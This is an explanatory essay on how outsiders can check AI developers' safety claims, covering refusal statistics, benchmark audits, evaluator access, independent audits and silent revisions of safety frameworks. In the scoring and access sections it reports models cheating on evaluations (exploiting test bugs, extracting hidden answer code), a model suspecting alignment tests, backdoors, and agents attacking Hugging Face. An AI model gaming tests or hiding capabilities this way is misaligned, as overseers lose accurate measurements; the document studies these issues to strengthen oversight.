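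The developer might also edit the system card later, so a good reference includes the date and a saved copy. The copy is more useful with a hash, a short string of characters that software calculates from a file's contents. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash, so two people can compare hashes to confirm that they have the same document. If an independent archive recorded the hash in March, a reader can also show that a file is the March version. The same method works for company policies, since a reader may want to prove that a promise once had different wording.

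A hash can show that a file is unchanged, but not that its contents are true. If the developer miscounted its refusals, the hash would still match the file containing the wrong number. Tracing the claim has the same limit, since it establishes only that the developer reported 194 refusals.

### Recomputing it

To check the count, a journalist needs item-level results, in this case a spreadsheet with 200 rows. Each row would list an identifier for the request, its subject, the mark and, where safe to publish, the model's answer. The journalist could add up the marks in seconds, but the spreadsheet is more valuable for asking questions about the total.

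One is how precise the total is. The developer could have picked 200 other requests about weapons and got a slightly different result. The Wilson interval estimates the range of underlying refusal rates that are reasonably compatible with the result:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of requests that the model refused, n is the number of requests, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.97 and n = 200, the Wilson interval runs from 93.6% to 98.6%. A simpler formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), works badly near 100%. If a model refused all 200 requests, the simpler formula would give an interval of zero width, as if the model could never fail to refuse. The Wilson interval would run from 98.1% to 100%.

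If a rival model refused 95% of the same requests, its rate would fall well inside the first model's interval, so the test couldn't distinguish the two. The journalist could make a more sensitive comparison using only the requests on which the models differ. In the best case for the first model, the rival failed on the same six requests and four others. But if the models were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same model 12.5% of the time (2 × 0.5⁴), which is too often to rule out chance. With separate sets of requests, the developer would need about 740 for each model to distinguish a 2-point gap from chance.

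Many safety tests are smaller than this. SimpleSafetyTests, one of the five benchmarks in HELM Safety, has 100 prompts, so a score of 97% would have an interval from 91.5% to 99.0%. These intervals are also valid only if the items are a random sample of the requests that matter. They don't account for a developer picking easy items, and a result about weapons doesn't apply to fraud.

### Stating the scoring rule

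The journalist also needs to know how the developer turned answers into marks. Suppose 14 of the 194 refusals were partial, meaning that the model declined but then gave some of the information anyway. There are at least three ways to count them:

| Treatment of the 14 partial refusals | Calculation | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as refusals | 194 / 200 | 97.0% |
| Leave them out | 180 / 186 | 96.8% |
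| Count them as failures | 180 / 200 | 90.0% |

The effect can be much larger in a real evaluation. METR, a third-party evaluator, measures a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June, METR (2026) published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had caught the model cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

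| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

All three figures describe GPT-5.6 Sol on the same set of tasks, so a dashboard that printed only one could make the model look ordinary or extraordinary. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Excluding attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR had few long tasks to begin with; according to The Decoder, only five of its 228 tasks take 16 hours or longer.

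The effect appears in more than one model. OpenAI's playbook describes how METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 once human reviewers identified the successes that came from cheating. OpenAI wants reports to explain which successes the evaluators disqualified and why. This is sensible because a reader who disagrees with some of those decisions can then work out how much they affect the estimate.

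A scoring rule can also hide a difference between models. In its report on o3, OpenAI used a version of SecureBio's virology test with one correct answer per question, and o3 tied with the older o1 at 59%. Reed and colleagues point out that when SecureBio used its harder version, which requires a model to find every correct answer, o3 beat o1 by about 9 points. OpenAI stated which version it used, but few readers would have known that the choice could hide an improvement in virology knowledge.

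Missing marks can distort the rate too, since model judges sometimes refuse to grade harmful answers. When Kaiyom and colleagues tried Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a judge in 2024, it marked only 72.8% of one model's answers. Dropping the unmarked answers would remove many of the worst ones and make the model look safer. A journalist can spot this by counting the rows if the developer lists the unmarked answers.

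### What a total can hide

The spreadsheet might also show that all six complete failures were among the 20 requests about biological weapons. The model would then have at least partly refused every other request, but only 70% of the biological ones. With only 20 requests, the interval around that 70% is wide, from 48% to 85%, but even its upper end is far below 97%. The headline figure would be seriously misleading for someone worried about biological weapons.

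Spreadsheets from different testers are hard to compare because they use different column names, scales and file formats. Every Eval Ever, a project linked to a research group, the EvalEval coalition, offers a standard record that software can read. It has fields for who ran the test, the model, how they accessed it, the settings and the scores, and testers can attach a file of item-level results. It also specifies whether a high score is good. A score of 0.31 could be good on a test of toxic language, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. If a contributor doesn't know a setting, the record marks it as missing instead of filling in a default.

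Batzner and colleagues acknowledge that a shared format can't make companies provide missing information. It also can't show that the marks are right. A journalist who gets 194 from the spreadsheet has confirmed the developer's arithmetic, but the judge may have misread some answers, and some of the requests may have been badly written.

### Inspecting the items

Faulty items are common enough to change what a benchmark score means. SWE-bench Verified was supposed to be a cleaned-up version of an older coding benchmark. Models must fix real bugs in open-source software, and hidden tests then check their fixes. Before OpenAI released the benchmark in 2024, three experts independently reviewed each candidate problem, and 500 passed.

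In February 2026, OpenAI reported what it had found when it looked again. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in the tests or the problem descriptions for at least 59.4% of them:

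| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| The tests demand details that a correct fix doesn't need | 35.5% |
| The tests check for features that the problem doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the hidden tests require a function named "get_annotation". The problem description never mentions that name, so a programmer who fixed the bug correctly but called the function something else would fail the tests.

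The 59.4% applies only to problems that a strong model found difficult, which are more likely than the rest to be faulty. That is 82 faulty problems, or about 16% of the full 500, and the audit did not cover 362 of the 500. Still, the best score at the time was 80.9%, so faults in the test could have accounted for much of the remaining gap to 100%. OpenAI had a commercial interest in how people read this benchmark, but it published examples with task numbers that others can look up.

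An outsider with results from many models can search for suspicious items without reading them all. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) uses a method from educational testing that correlates the score on one item with the score on all the others. The correlation should be positive, since models that do well overall should tend to do well on each item. If it is near zero or negative, the item may be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key. On a refusal test, the item might be a harmless request mislabelled as harmful, so the most sensible models fail by answering it.

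The same paper found a problem with an entire test. One part of bAbI, an old reasoning benchmark, gives a model facts such as "wolves are afraid of mice" and "Emily is a wolf", then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the items by which models got them right, the correct answer was always "sheep" in one group, nearly always "wolf" in another, and usually "mouse" or "cat" in the third. Scores therefore seem to depend partly on which animal a model tends to name, not just on how well it reasons, and the totals alone could not have revealed this.

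Methods like these require results from many models on the same items, and someone has to collect them. The paper's archive, OpenEval, has more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models.

### Rerunning the test

Anyone who recomputes a score relies on the developer's record of the model's answers. To check that record, a specialist has to send the requests to the model again. This requires the test items, the marking instructions, the code, and access to the same version of the model with the same safeguards.

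Open test code makes a safety claim much easier to check. The UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect* is a free framework for running evaluations, and Emmerson and colleagues built the Systemic Risk Index on it. The institute's *Log Files* explains that each Inspect log includes the task, the model and its settings, and each item's input, output, target answer and score. For several major providers, Inspect can also save the identifier of each request, so a tester who gets a strange answer can ask the company about that specific request.

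Even with good code, two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to the model. Batzner and colleagues reran three models on 14 benchmarks from Stanford's HELM project and compared the results with the official ones item by item. On one benchmark, the two runs used the same recipe but completely different questions, because a change in the data-processing software had reordered the rows. They found this by comparing hashes of the items. On another, the official answers from one family of models were blank and scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores.

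A blank answer would be more misleading on a refusal test, because a careless scoring rule could count it as a refusal. A technical fault would then make the model look safer. This is another reason to publish the model's answers, or at least to note which ones were blank.

Suppose a university team reruns the 200 requests from the invented claim and gets 189 refusals instead of 194. The difference alone doesn't show that the developer cheated, so the team should compare the two spreadsheets and repeat the requests whose results changed. If those results vary from run to run, chance is a likely explanation. If the model consistently answers the requests, the developer may have tested a different version or used an extra filter.

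Access to the model is often the main obstacle to checking a safety claim. Anyone can keep a copy of an open-weight model and test it years later, but a developer can withdraw an old version of a closed model. The developer may also ban an account that sends 200 requests for help with weapons. Two hundred short requests cost little, but Batzner and colleagues conservatively estimate that repeating all the runs in their collection would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

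A successful rerun shows that the result is repeatable, but if the requests are unrealistically blunt, the model will refuse them just as often the second time. The team would learn more by writing 200 new requests about the same subjects, because a much lower refusal rate on the new set would suggest that the original set was too easy or that the model had seen it in training.

### Challenging a result

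The most demanding check also depends on the developer's cooperation. Suppose a chemist reads the 14 partial refusals and reports that nine contain instructions specific enough to be useful. If the developer agrees, it should count those nine as failures, which lowers the refusal rate from 97% to 92.5% (185 out of 200). It should also publish the old figure, the new one, the date and the reason. If it published only the new figure, readers who remembered the old one couldn't tell whether the model had become worse or the marking stricter.

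Inspect has a function for changing a score, which lets people record their name and reason. It keeps the original value in the log and recalculates the totals. Every Eval Ever doesn't allow anyone to overwrite accepted records. Contributors add a correction or retraction instead, so the mistake remains visible.

When published results conflict, it is sometimes right to keep both. Published scores for Meta's LLaMA 65B on a well-known knowledge test include 63.7 and 48.8. Differences in evaluation software caused this gap, which is big enough to make one score look like a mistake. Every Eval Ever stores both scores as valid, with the details that explain why they differ.

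Critics can be wrong too, so it is fair to let developers reply. Before finalising their assessments of the three model reports, Reed and colleagues sent their findings to each company's safety team and invited objections.

A correction may later need correcting too. In February, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified, while acknowledging that it was not perfect. NeuronFeed reports that OpenAI later also audited SWE-bench Pro and found serious faults in about 30% of its 731 public tasks. Someone who found only the February post would still think OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro. Ideally, a correction appears on the original page as well as in a new announcement.

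A public list of corrections is a good sign, but an empty list could mean that the results are sound, that nobody has examined them closely, or that the developer ignores complaints. A developer that has accepted and explained a few embarrassing corrections gives readers more reason to trust it than one that has never published any.

### When publishing the items spoils the test

Outsiders can best inspect and rerun a test when its items are public, but public items can leak into training data. To check for such leaks, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and found that all three had been trained on at least some of them. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and its solution, including the exact line numbers of the code change.

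Leaked test items make a model look more capable on a coding test, but on a refusal test they make it look safer, so the Systemic Risk Index excludes items in their published wording from its scores. Some items are also hazardous in themselves, because a precise question about making a pathogen more dangerous can point a reader to the critical step. A model's correct answer to such a question is even more hazardous.

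*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that openness can help with leaks, because developers can't remove test items from their training data if they don't know what the items are. Publishers can also add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find and remove the items. Both methods work only if developers do the filtering. The problems in SWE-bench Verified were public and well known, and the models had still seen them. But the audit that exposed the faulty tests would have been impossible for outsiders if OpenAI had kept the problems private. The paper accepts that some items may need protection, and suggests holding some back, vetting who gets access, or delaying their release.

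The simplest compromise is to release a sample of the test questions. Reed and colleagues think even one example would help readers a lot. For Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported results on a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers couldn't tell whether the questions required simple facts or complex planning. Publishing one question, with dangerous details removed, would have made this clearer.

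A sample is weaker evidence about the quality of the whole test, particularly if the developer chooses it. If 26 of the 200 requests were faulty, an outsider who checked 20 at random would still have about a 5% chance of finding no faults, so a clean sample can't rule out a fairly serious problem. A sample can also help show whether a model was trained on the public items, which is probably the case if it does much better on them than on similar private ones.

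Another option is to keep all the items private and have a third party rerun the test. This protects hazardous material, and the third party can look for the same kinds of faults that OpenAI's engineers found. But other readers have to trust the third party's competence and independence. The items may also not stay entirely private, because testing a closed model through the developer's own service means sending them to the developer's computers. The developer has to agree not to store the items or train on them, and outsiders can't easily check that it complies.

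Testers can also replace the items regularly so that a leak soon becomes useless, but then scores from different years are no longer comparable. If a model refuses 97% of this year's requests and its predecessor refused 94% of last year's, the new requests may just be easier. When METR expanded its set of tasks and moved to new software, it dealt with this by retesting earlier models under the new set-up. That only works while the earlier models are still available. Hiring experts to write new items is also expensive, and items written by language models are less reliable.

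A tester that regularly replaces its test items can publish the retired ones that aren't hazardous, together with every model's answers and marks. Outsiders would be checking old results, too late to affect the release of those models. But if they found that a third of the retired items were faulty, they would have good reason to doubt the scores on the new set, at least if the same people wrote it.

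## Who can vouch for evidence that stays confidential?

Developers can often publish old test items after replacing them, but they have good reasons to keep some evidence, such as hazardous test answers, private indefinitely. A list of prompts that get past a company's filters would help attackers, and details of its training data would help competitors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives similar reasons for not publishing everything relevant to the company's safety work.

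Trade secrets are difficult to handle because they can also be safety evidence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes arguments and redactions over information that a developer considers crucial intellectual property but an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, if a training method accidentally rewarded a model for cheating, both a rival company and anyone worried about the model would be interested in the document describing it.

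When evidence stays confidential, outsiders have to rely on someone who has seen it. To decide how far to trust that person, outsiders need to know what the developer showed them and whether the developer could stop them from publishing unfavorable findings.

### What an auditor would examine

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits of the companies with the most capable models. Auditors would use non-public information to verify a company's safety and security claims, and would compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

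The audit would cover the whole company, because an auditor who checks only the main product can reach a true but misleading conclusion. For example, the company may also have an internal model with more permissions and weaker safeguards, or it may change a filter the week after the test. It may protect its public service well but leave the model on a poorly secured research server, where a thief could copy it and run it without filters. Auditors would therefore also examine the company's computing hardware and how its managers decide whether to release a model.

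Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how confident an auditor can be in a conclusion. Each level would justify a different kind of public statement:

| Level | What the auditor gets | Example of a public conclusion | What the auditor could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks or months with several versions of one system, plus a few internal documents | Three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with new kinds of cyber-attack | Anything the company hides, and abilities that take skill to draw out |
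| AAL-2 | Months of deeper access, unredacted safety documents and interviews with staff | The auditor reproduced the company's own capability tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure | Secret training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3 | Years of full access, with authority to examine anything | Computing records show no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring itself |
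| AAL-4 | Continuous checks by several teams, tamper-evident records and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed restrictions, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Entirely new ways of evading the checks |

The AAL-1 conclusion covers only one system and one kind of harm, and the auditor has relied largely on the company's own statements for everything else. If a dashboard shortened the conclusion to "independently audited", readers would have far more confidence in it than the auditor did.

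An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible, so an assurance level also isn't a safety grade. Published conclusions will probably lean positive, though, because companies can fix problems before the report comes out. Fixing them is good for safety, but readers would learn more if the report also listed what the company had to fix.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate, with a lot of uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027 if serious investment began soon.

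Several of the paper's authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, nonprofits that would probably get more work if audits became standard. That is a reason to examine the recommendations carefully, though people who have done audits are also likely to know where audits go wrong.

### How much access an evaluator needs

An auditor who wants to know whether a model has dangerous capabilities has to test it or rely on someone who has. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, set out three access levels for these tests. Whereas the AALs describe confidence in a conclusion, the access levels (ALs) describe what the developer gives the evaluator:

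| | AL1 | AL2 | AL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Send it prompts and read its answers and reasoning, with filters on or off | Also train it further on chosen data, and see the probability it gives each possible next word | Also inspect and change its internal workings |
| Information | Topics in the training data, a list of safeguards, and brief statements about the company's own tests | Also the detailed methods behind those tests | Also the full internal test reports and a breakdown of the training data |
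| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| When it might be enough | A minor update or a low-risk model | A significant jump in capability | A major jump, or a release that depends on the result |

AL1 is known as black-box access, AL2 as grey-box and AL3 as white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read the responses. Suppose a model has a flaw that makes it help with a cyber-attack in response to one in every 100,000 prompts of a certain kind. An evaluator who sends 10,000 of them has about a 10% chance of seeing the flaw at least once (1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰), but a product that received a million a day would fail about ten times a day. With white-box access, the evaluator can use the model's internal signals to search for the prompts that trigger the flaw.

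More information about the model doesn't fully make up for this. Charnock and colleagues point out that a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, would be very hard to find with black-box testing even if the evaluator had the complete training data.

A result can also look more reassuring than it is to an evaluator who sees only the model's answers. OpenAI describes a test in which Apollo led GPT-5.5 to believe that high scores might block its release. The model answered correctly anyway, so there was little sign that it was deliberately underperforming. But Apollo could also read the model's reasoning. In 52% of the test samples and none of the comparison samples, it found at least moderate signs that the model suspected an alignment test.

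Time is often the tightest limit. Charnock and colleagues use the EU code of practice's figure of 20 working days, the period it gives as appropriate for most evaluations. Outside evaluators had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. That is enough to run existing tests, but rarely enough to design new ones or repeat those that went wrong. Giving such a team many internal documents wouldn't help much, because nobody would have time to read them.

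Developers take some risk when they give evaluators more access. An evaluator could leak a way around the filters, or use the probabilities to work out details of the model's design. Evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Developers can reduce these risks by keeping the model on their own servers, limiting each evaluator's access to what the job requires, and recording what evaluators do. Charnock and colleagues think companies could already offer AL2 safely. As of January, they knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

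### Who decides what evaluators can publish

An evaluator's access is of little use to the public if the evaluator can't report what it found. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that outside assessors signed non-disclosure agreements and that OpenAI reviewed and approved their publications for confidentiality and accuracy. METR, Apollo and the security firm Irregular published reports after such a review.

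The contract excerpts that OpenAI released with the post define confidential information to include the outputs of unreleased models, the evaluator's own work and the terms of the contract. An evaluator who found a problem in an unreleased model needed written approval to publish the finding.

A company should be able to point out mistakes in a draft, but requiring its approval would give it a veto. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and respond to preliminary conclusions. Auditors would record the objections and how they handled them. Readers could then see what the company disputed.

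OpenAI also has outsiders review its methods when repeating a test would take too many resources. Before releasing gpt-oss, an open-weight model, it retrained the model to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make it. Outside assessors reviewed the methods and results and recommended changes. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected others. Such a review can reveal a badly designed experiment, but reviewers who don't rerun the experiment still depend on OpenAI's record of it.

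METR has found some useful ways to tell readers about evidence they can't see. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (METR, 2026) covers the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with AI automating research and development. METR drew on evidence from an earlier review, including five passages that Anthropic had removed from a public report and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark each place where non-public evidence informed its conclusions.

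METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It opens with a statement that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions. Readers can't check the missing evidence, but they know METR saw it and didn't think it would change its conclusions.

Some questions can't be answered from outside. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood Research needed OpenAI's transcripts for their August 2026 investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, and that they received a more complete set only on their last visit.

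### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, with the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman of OpenAI promised them "employee-like access", and OpenAI said they should have "editorial independence". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why evaluators wanted this access. Tests of a finished model come too late to catch problems that arise during training or internal use, and they reveal little about whether the company's monitors work.

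The negotiations were harder than the pledges suggested. Two people familiar with them told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over full reports and would redact only confidential information.

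On 15 October, Anthropic announced that a METR team had started receiving employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and the assessors' own announcements describe their tasks:

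| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by reward), and how well its monitors work | METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's alignment tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking | Six weeks on site, with findings for OpenAI and the public |
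| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The tasks are important, and the assessors can see a lot that earlier evaluators couldn't. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code, datasets and training results, and will be able to query unfinished versions of models. The arrangement is closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in its duration and the documents available. But OpenAI and Apollo have agreed in advance which claims, models and periods the work covers, so its findings won't necessarily apply to the rest of the company.

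Assessors also have restricted access to staff. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and none can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

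Another rule limits what Apollo can publish from what it hears. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a weekend. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as explaining that it can publish information from such a conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can tell readers about the refusal and how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

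Employees may be reluctant to speak up. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were really dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Even if OpenAI is right, their former colleagues may decide that talking to an assessor isn't worth the risk.

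Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but argues that it falls short of Altman's promise. He is right on the published terms, since ordinary employees don't need permission to talk to most of their colleagues. Apollo itself calls the work a pilot *towards* embedded evaluations. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. This right is valuable because it lets readers discount the findings where access was poor.

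These arrangements are voluntary, and the companies can change them. The White House accord that the leading developers signed in September calls for independent evaluation, but Reuters notes that it doesn't specify how evaluators should carry it out. Illinois goes further with SB 315, which legally requires annual independent audits from 2028. But Brundage and colleagues warn that some conclusions could become misleading within days or weeks, well before the next annual audit.

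### Will auditors go easy on the companies that pay them?

Anthropic and OpenAI choose who evaluates them. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline the money, and it says payment never depends on the results. But Brundage and colleagues point out that an auditor may still worry that future work or access depends on what it finds. They add that letting companies choose their own auditors has repeatedly caused problems in other industries.

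There is some evidence that even nonprofits feel this pressure. METR and Redwood, to their credit, disclosed that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their August report. They stood by their findings. Evaluators also publish embarrassing results, such as METR's on cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol. But outsiders can't tell how many criticisms an auditor softened before publication.

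One safeguard is to limit how much of an auditor's income comes from a single client. Other industries often use a benchmark of 10% or 15% of annual fees. An auditor that charged $1 million for an AAL-2 audit would need at least $10 million in total fees to stay within the 10% limit. If its only clients were five leading developers paying equal amounts, each would provide 20% of its income. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the usual limits may be impractical for such a small industry, although auditors could also take on other kinds of work.

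They also propose that auditors disclose financial ties, keep auditing separate from consulting and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditors and developers. An oversight body could inspect the auditors, as the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board has done in American finance since the scandals at Enron and other companies. At AAL-3, someone other than the audited company would have to pay for the audit. This would be the most direct remedy if the company also could not choose its auditor.

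Auditors can also have conflicts of interest that don't involve fees. Mowshowitz cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An income limit wouldn't cover a possible takeover, so auditors should disclose serious acquisition talks too. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult for an embedded team, which needs the company's cooperation to do almost anything.

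Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) raises a different worry, that companies might give the findings little weight in their decisions. An honest, well-funded auditor could find a serious problem and have no power to delay the release. Publishing the findings at least lets outsiders ask the company why it went ahead.

### What a dashboard should show about an audit

Outsiders can't rerun or recompute an audit that rests on confidential evidence, but a dashboard can give them enough information to decide how much weight it deserves. Here is how an entry might look for Apollo's work at OpenAI:

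| Field | What to record | Apollo and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The claims, models and dates covered, and what the audit left out | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers, for selected models and periods |
| Access | What the auditor could see and whom it could interview | Code, data, training results and unfinished models, but only approved staff |
| Payer | Who paid, how much, and any other ties | Whether Apollo accepted OpenAI's standard offer of payment, and its earlier joint research with OpenAI |
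| Right to publish | Who could edit, delay or block the report | Apollo publishes its conclusions, and OpenAI can redact confidential evidence but can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable |
| Findings | The auditor's own conclusion and its level of assurance, with a link to the report | Two reports planned |
| Unresolved points | Questions the auditor couldn't answer, important redactions and objections from the company | Any claim Apollo couldn't assess, and any statement OpenAI refused to confirm |

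The findings should be in the auditor's words, not the developer's. Until Apollo publishes its reports, a dashboard should list the audit as in progress and leave OpenAI's safety score unchanged.

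## Can readers tell when the evidence or the promises change?

Auditors often have to compare what a company does with what it promised. If the company has since rewritten the promise, an auditor who reads only the current version may approve something that the earlier version prohibited.

xAI has rewritten one of its clearest promises. In August 2025, it published a safety framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty benchmark. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the nonprofit The Midas Project, reports that a week later xAI released a coding model with a score of 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding. In June 2026, it replaced the limit with general criteria for acceptable risk and published no account of the change. Anyone who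 read only the June version would not know that xAI had ever set a number.

### Measuring silent revisions

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) measured how often readers could learn about such changes from the companies themselves. It covers 43 versions of safety frameworks from the 12 developers that have published them. Seven of these developers had issued at least two labelled versions. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions from these seven, looking for each old commitment in the new text and then for new commitments with no predecessor. This produced 710 commitments.

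Zhu calls a change material if it alters what a commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how firmly it binds the developer, what the developer discloses, or what happens as a result. Replacing "will" with "may" is material, but rewording a sentence without changing its force isn't. Dropping an item from a list that begins with "including" is also material, while dropping one that follows "for example" isn't.

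Zhu then compared each material change with the developer's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement, and gave it one of three codes:

| Code | What a reader of the account would learn | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | That the commitment changed, and in which direction | Meta stated that its response to a "high" risk had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |
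| Partially announced | Which commitment or group of commitments changed, but not how | Microsoft reported "adjusting the update cadence" when it moved from discussing improvements every six months to every twelve |
| Silent | Nothing specific about the change | OpenAI weakened a commitment to external research and government access, and none of the 12 items in its changelog mentions this |

The silent revision rate has a strict and a lenient version:

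strict rate = (S + P) / M

lenient rate = S / M

The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes. Of these, 118 were silent and the developer partially announced another 134. The strict rate counts both groups, which gives (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%. The lenient rate counts only the silent changes, which gives 118 / 392, or 30%.

The strict rate suits readers who want to know from the account alone whether a promise became weaker. An auditor willing to compare the two texts might prefer the lenient rate, because even a partial announcement helps them see where to look.

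Both rates depend on how finely Zhu divided the documents, because a company may describe ten related changes in one vague sentence. When Zhu counted whole sections instead of individual commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%. The rates also exclude xAI, which published no account of any of its four revisions. Counting its 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71%.

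### The threshold that lost its number

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025), a model reached this threshold if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, published seven months later, the company removed the "2x" and replaced "from 2020-2024 rates" with "from historical rates". Zhu coded this as a partial announcement because the company told readers it had "sharpened" its definitions but didn't mention removing the number.

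The old wording let outsiders ask whether progress had roughly doubled compared with 2020–2024, but the new wording leaves room for the company and its critics to disagree about the size of the acceleration and the baseline years.

Google DeepMind removed the dates as well as the phrase "e.g. 2x". The company could reply that the phrase was only an example, and Zhu's own rules usually treat examples as immaterial, but that reply wouldn't cover the dates. Another edit may matter more. The threshold used to describe a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate AI development, and it now describes one that "has been used" for this. Read literally, the new wording excludes a model that could cause the acceleration but hasn't yet done so.

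### Which way the commitments moved

Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it to another document or a non-binding section. Zhu counted changes that went in both directions as weakenings. Without them, the share is 70%.

The 75% figure leaves out 173 new commitments, 57 of them from Meta's 2026 rewrite. With these included, weakenings make up about 48% of all material changes, so the frameworks didn't necessarily become weaker overall. A count also can't show whether the new commitments matter as much as the old ones.

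Weakening a commitment may sometimes be sensible. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development if it could not meet its safety standards, and explained the decision at length. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* argues that, on balance, it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

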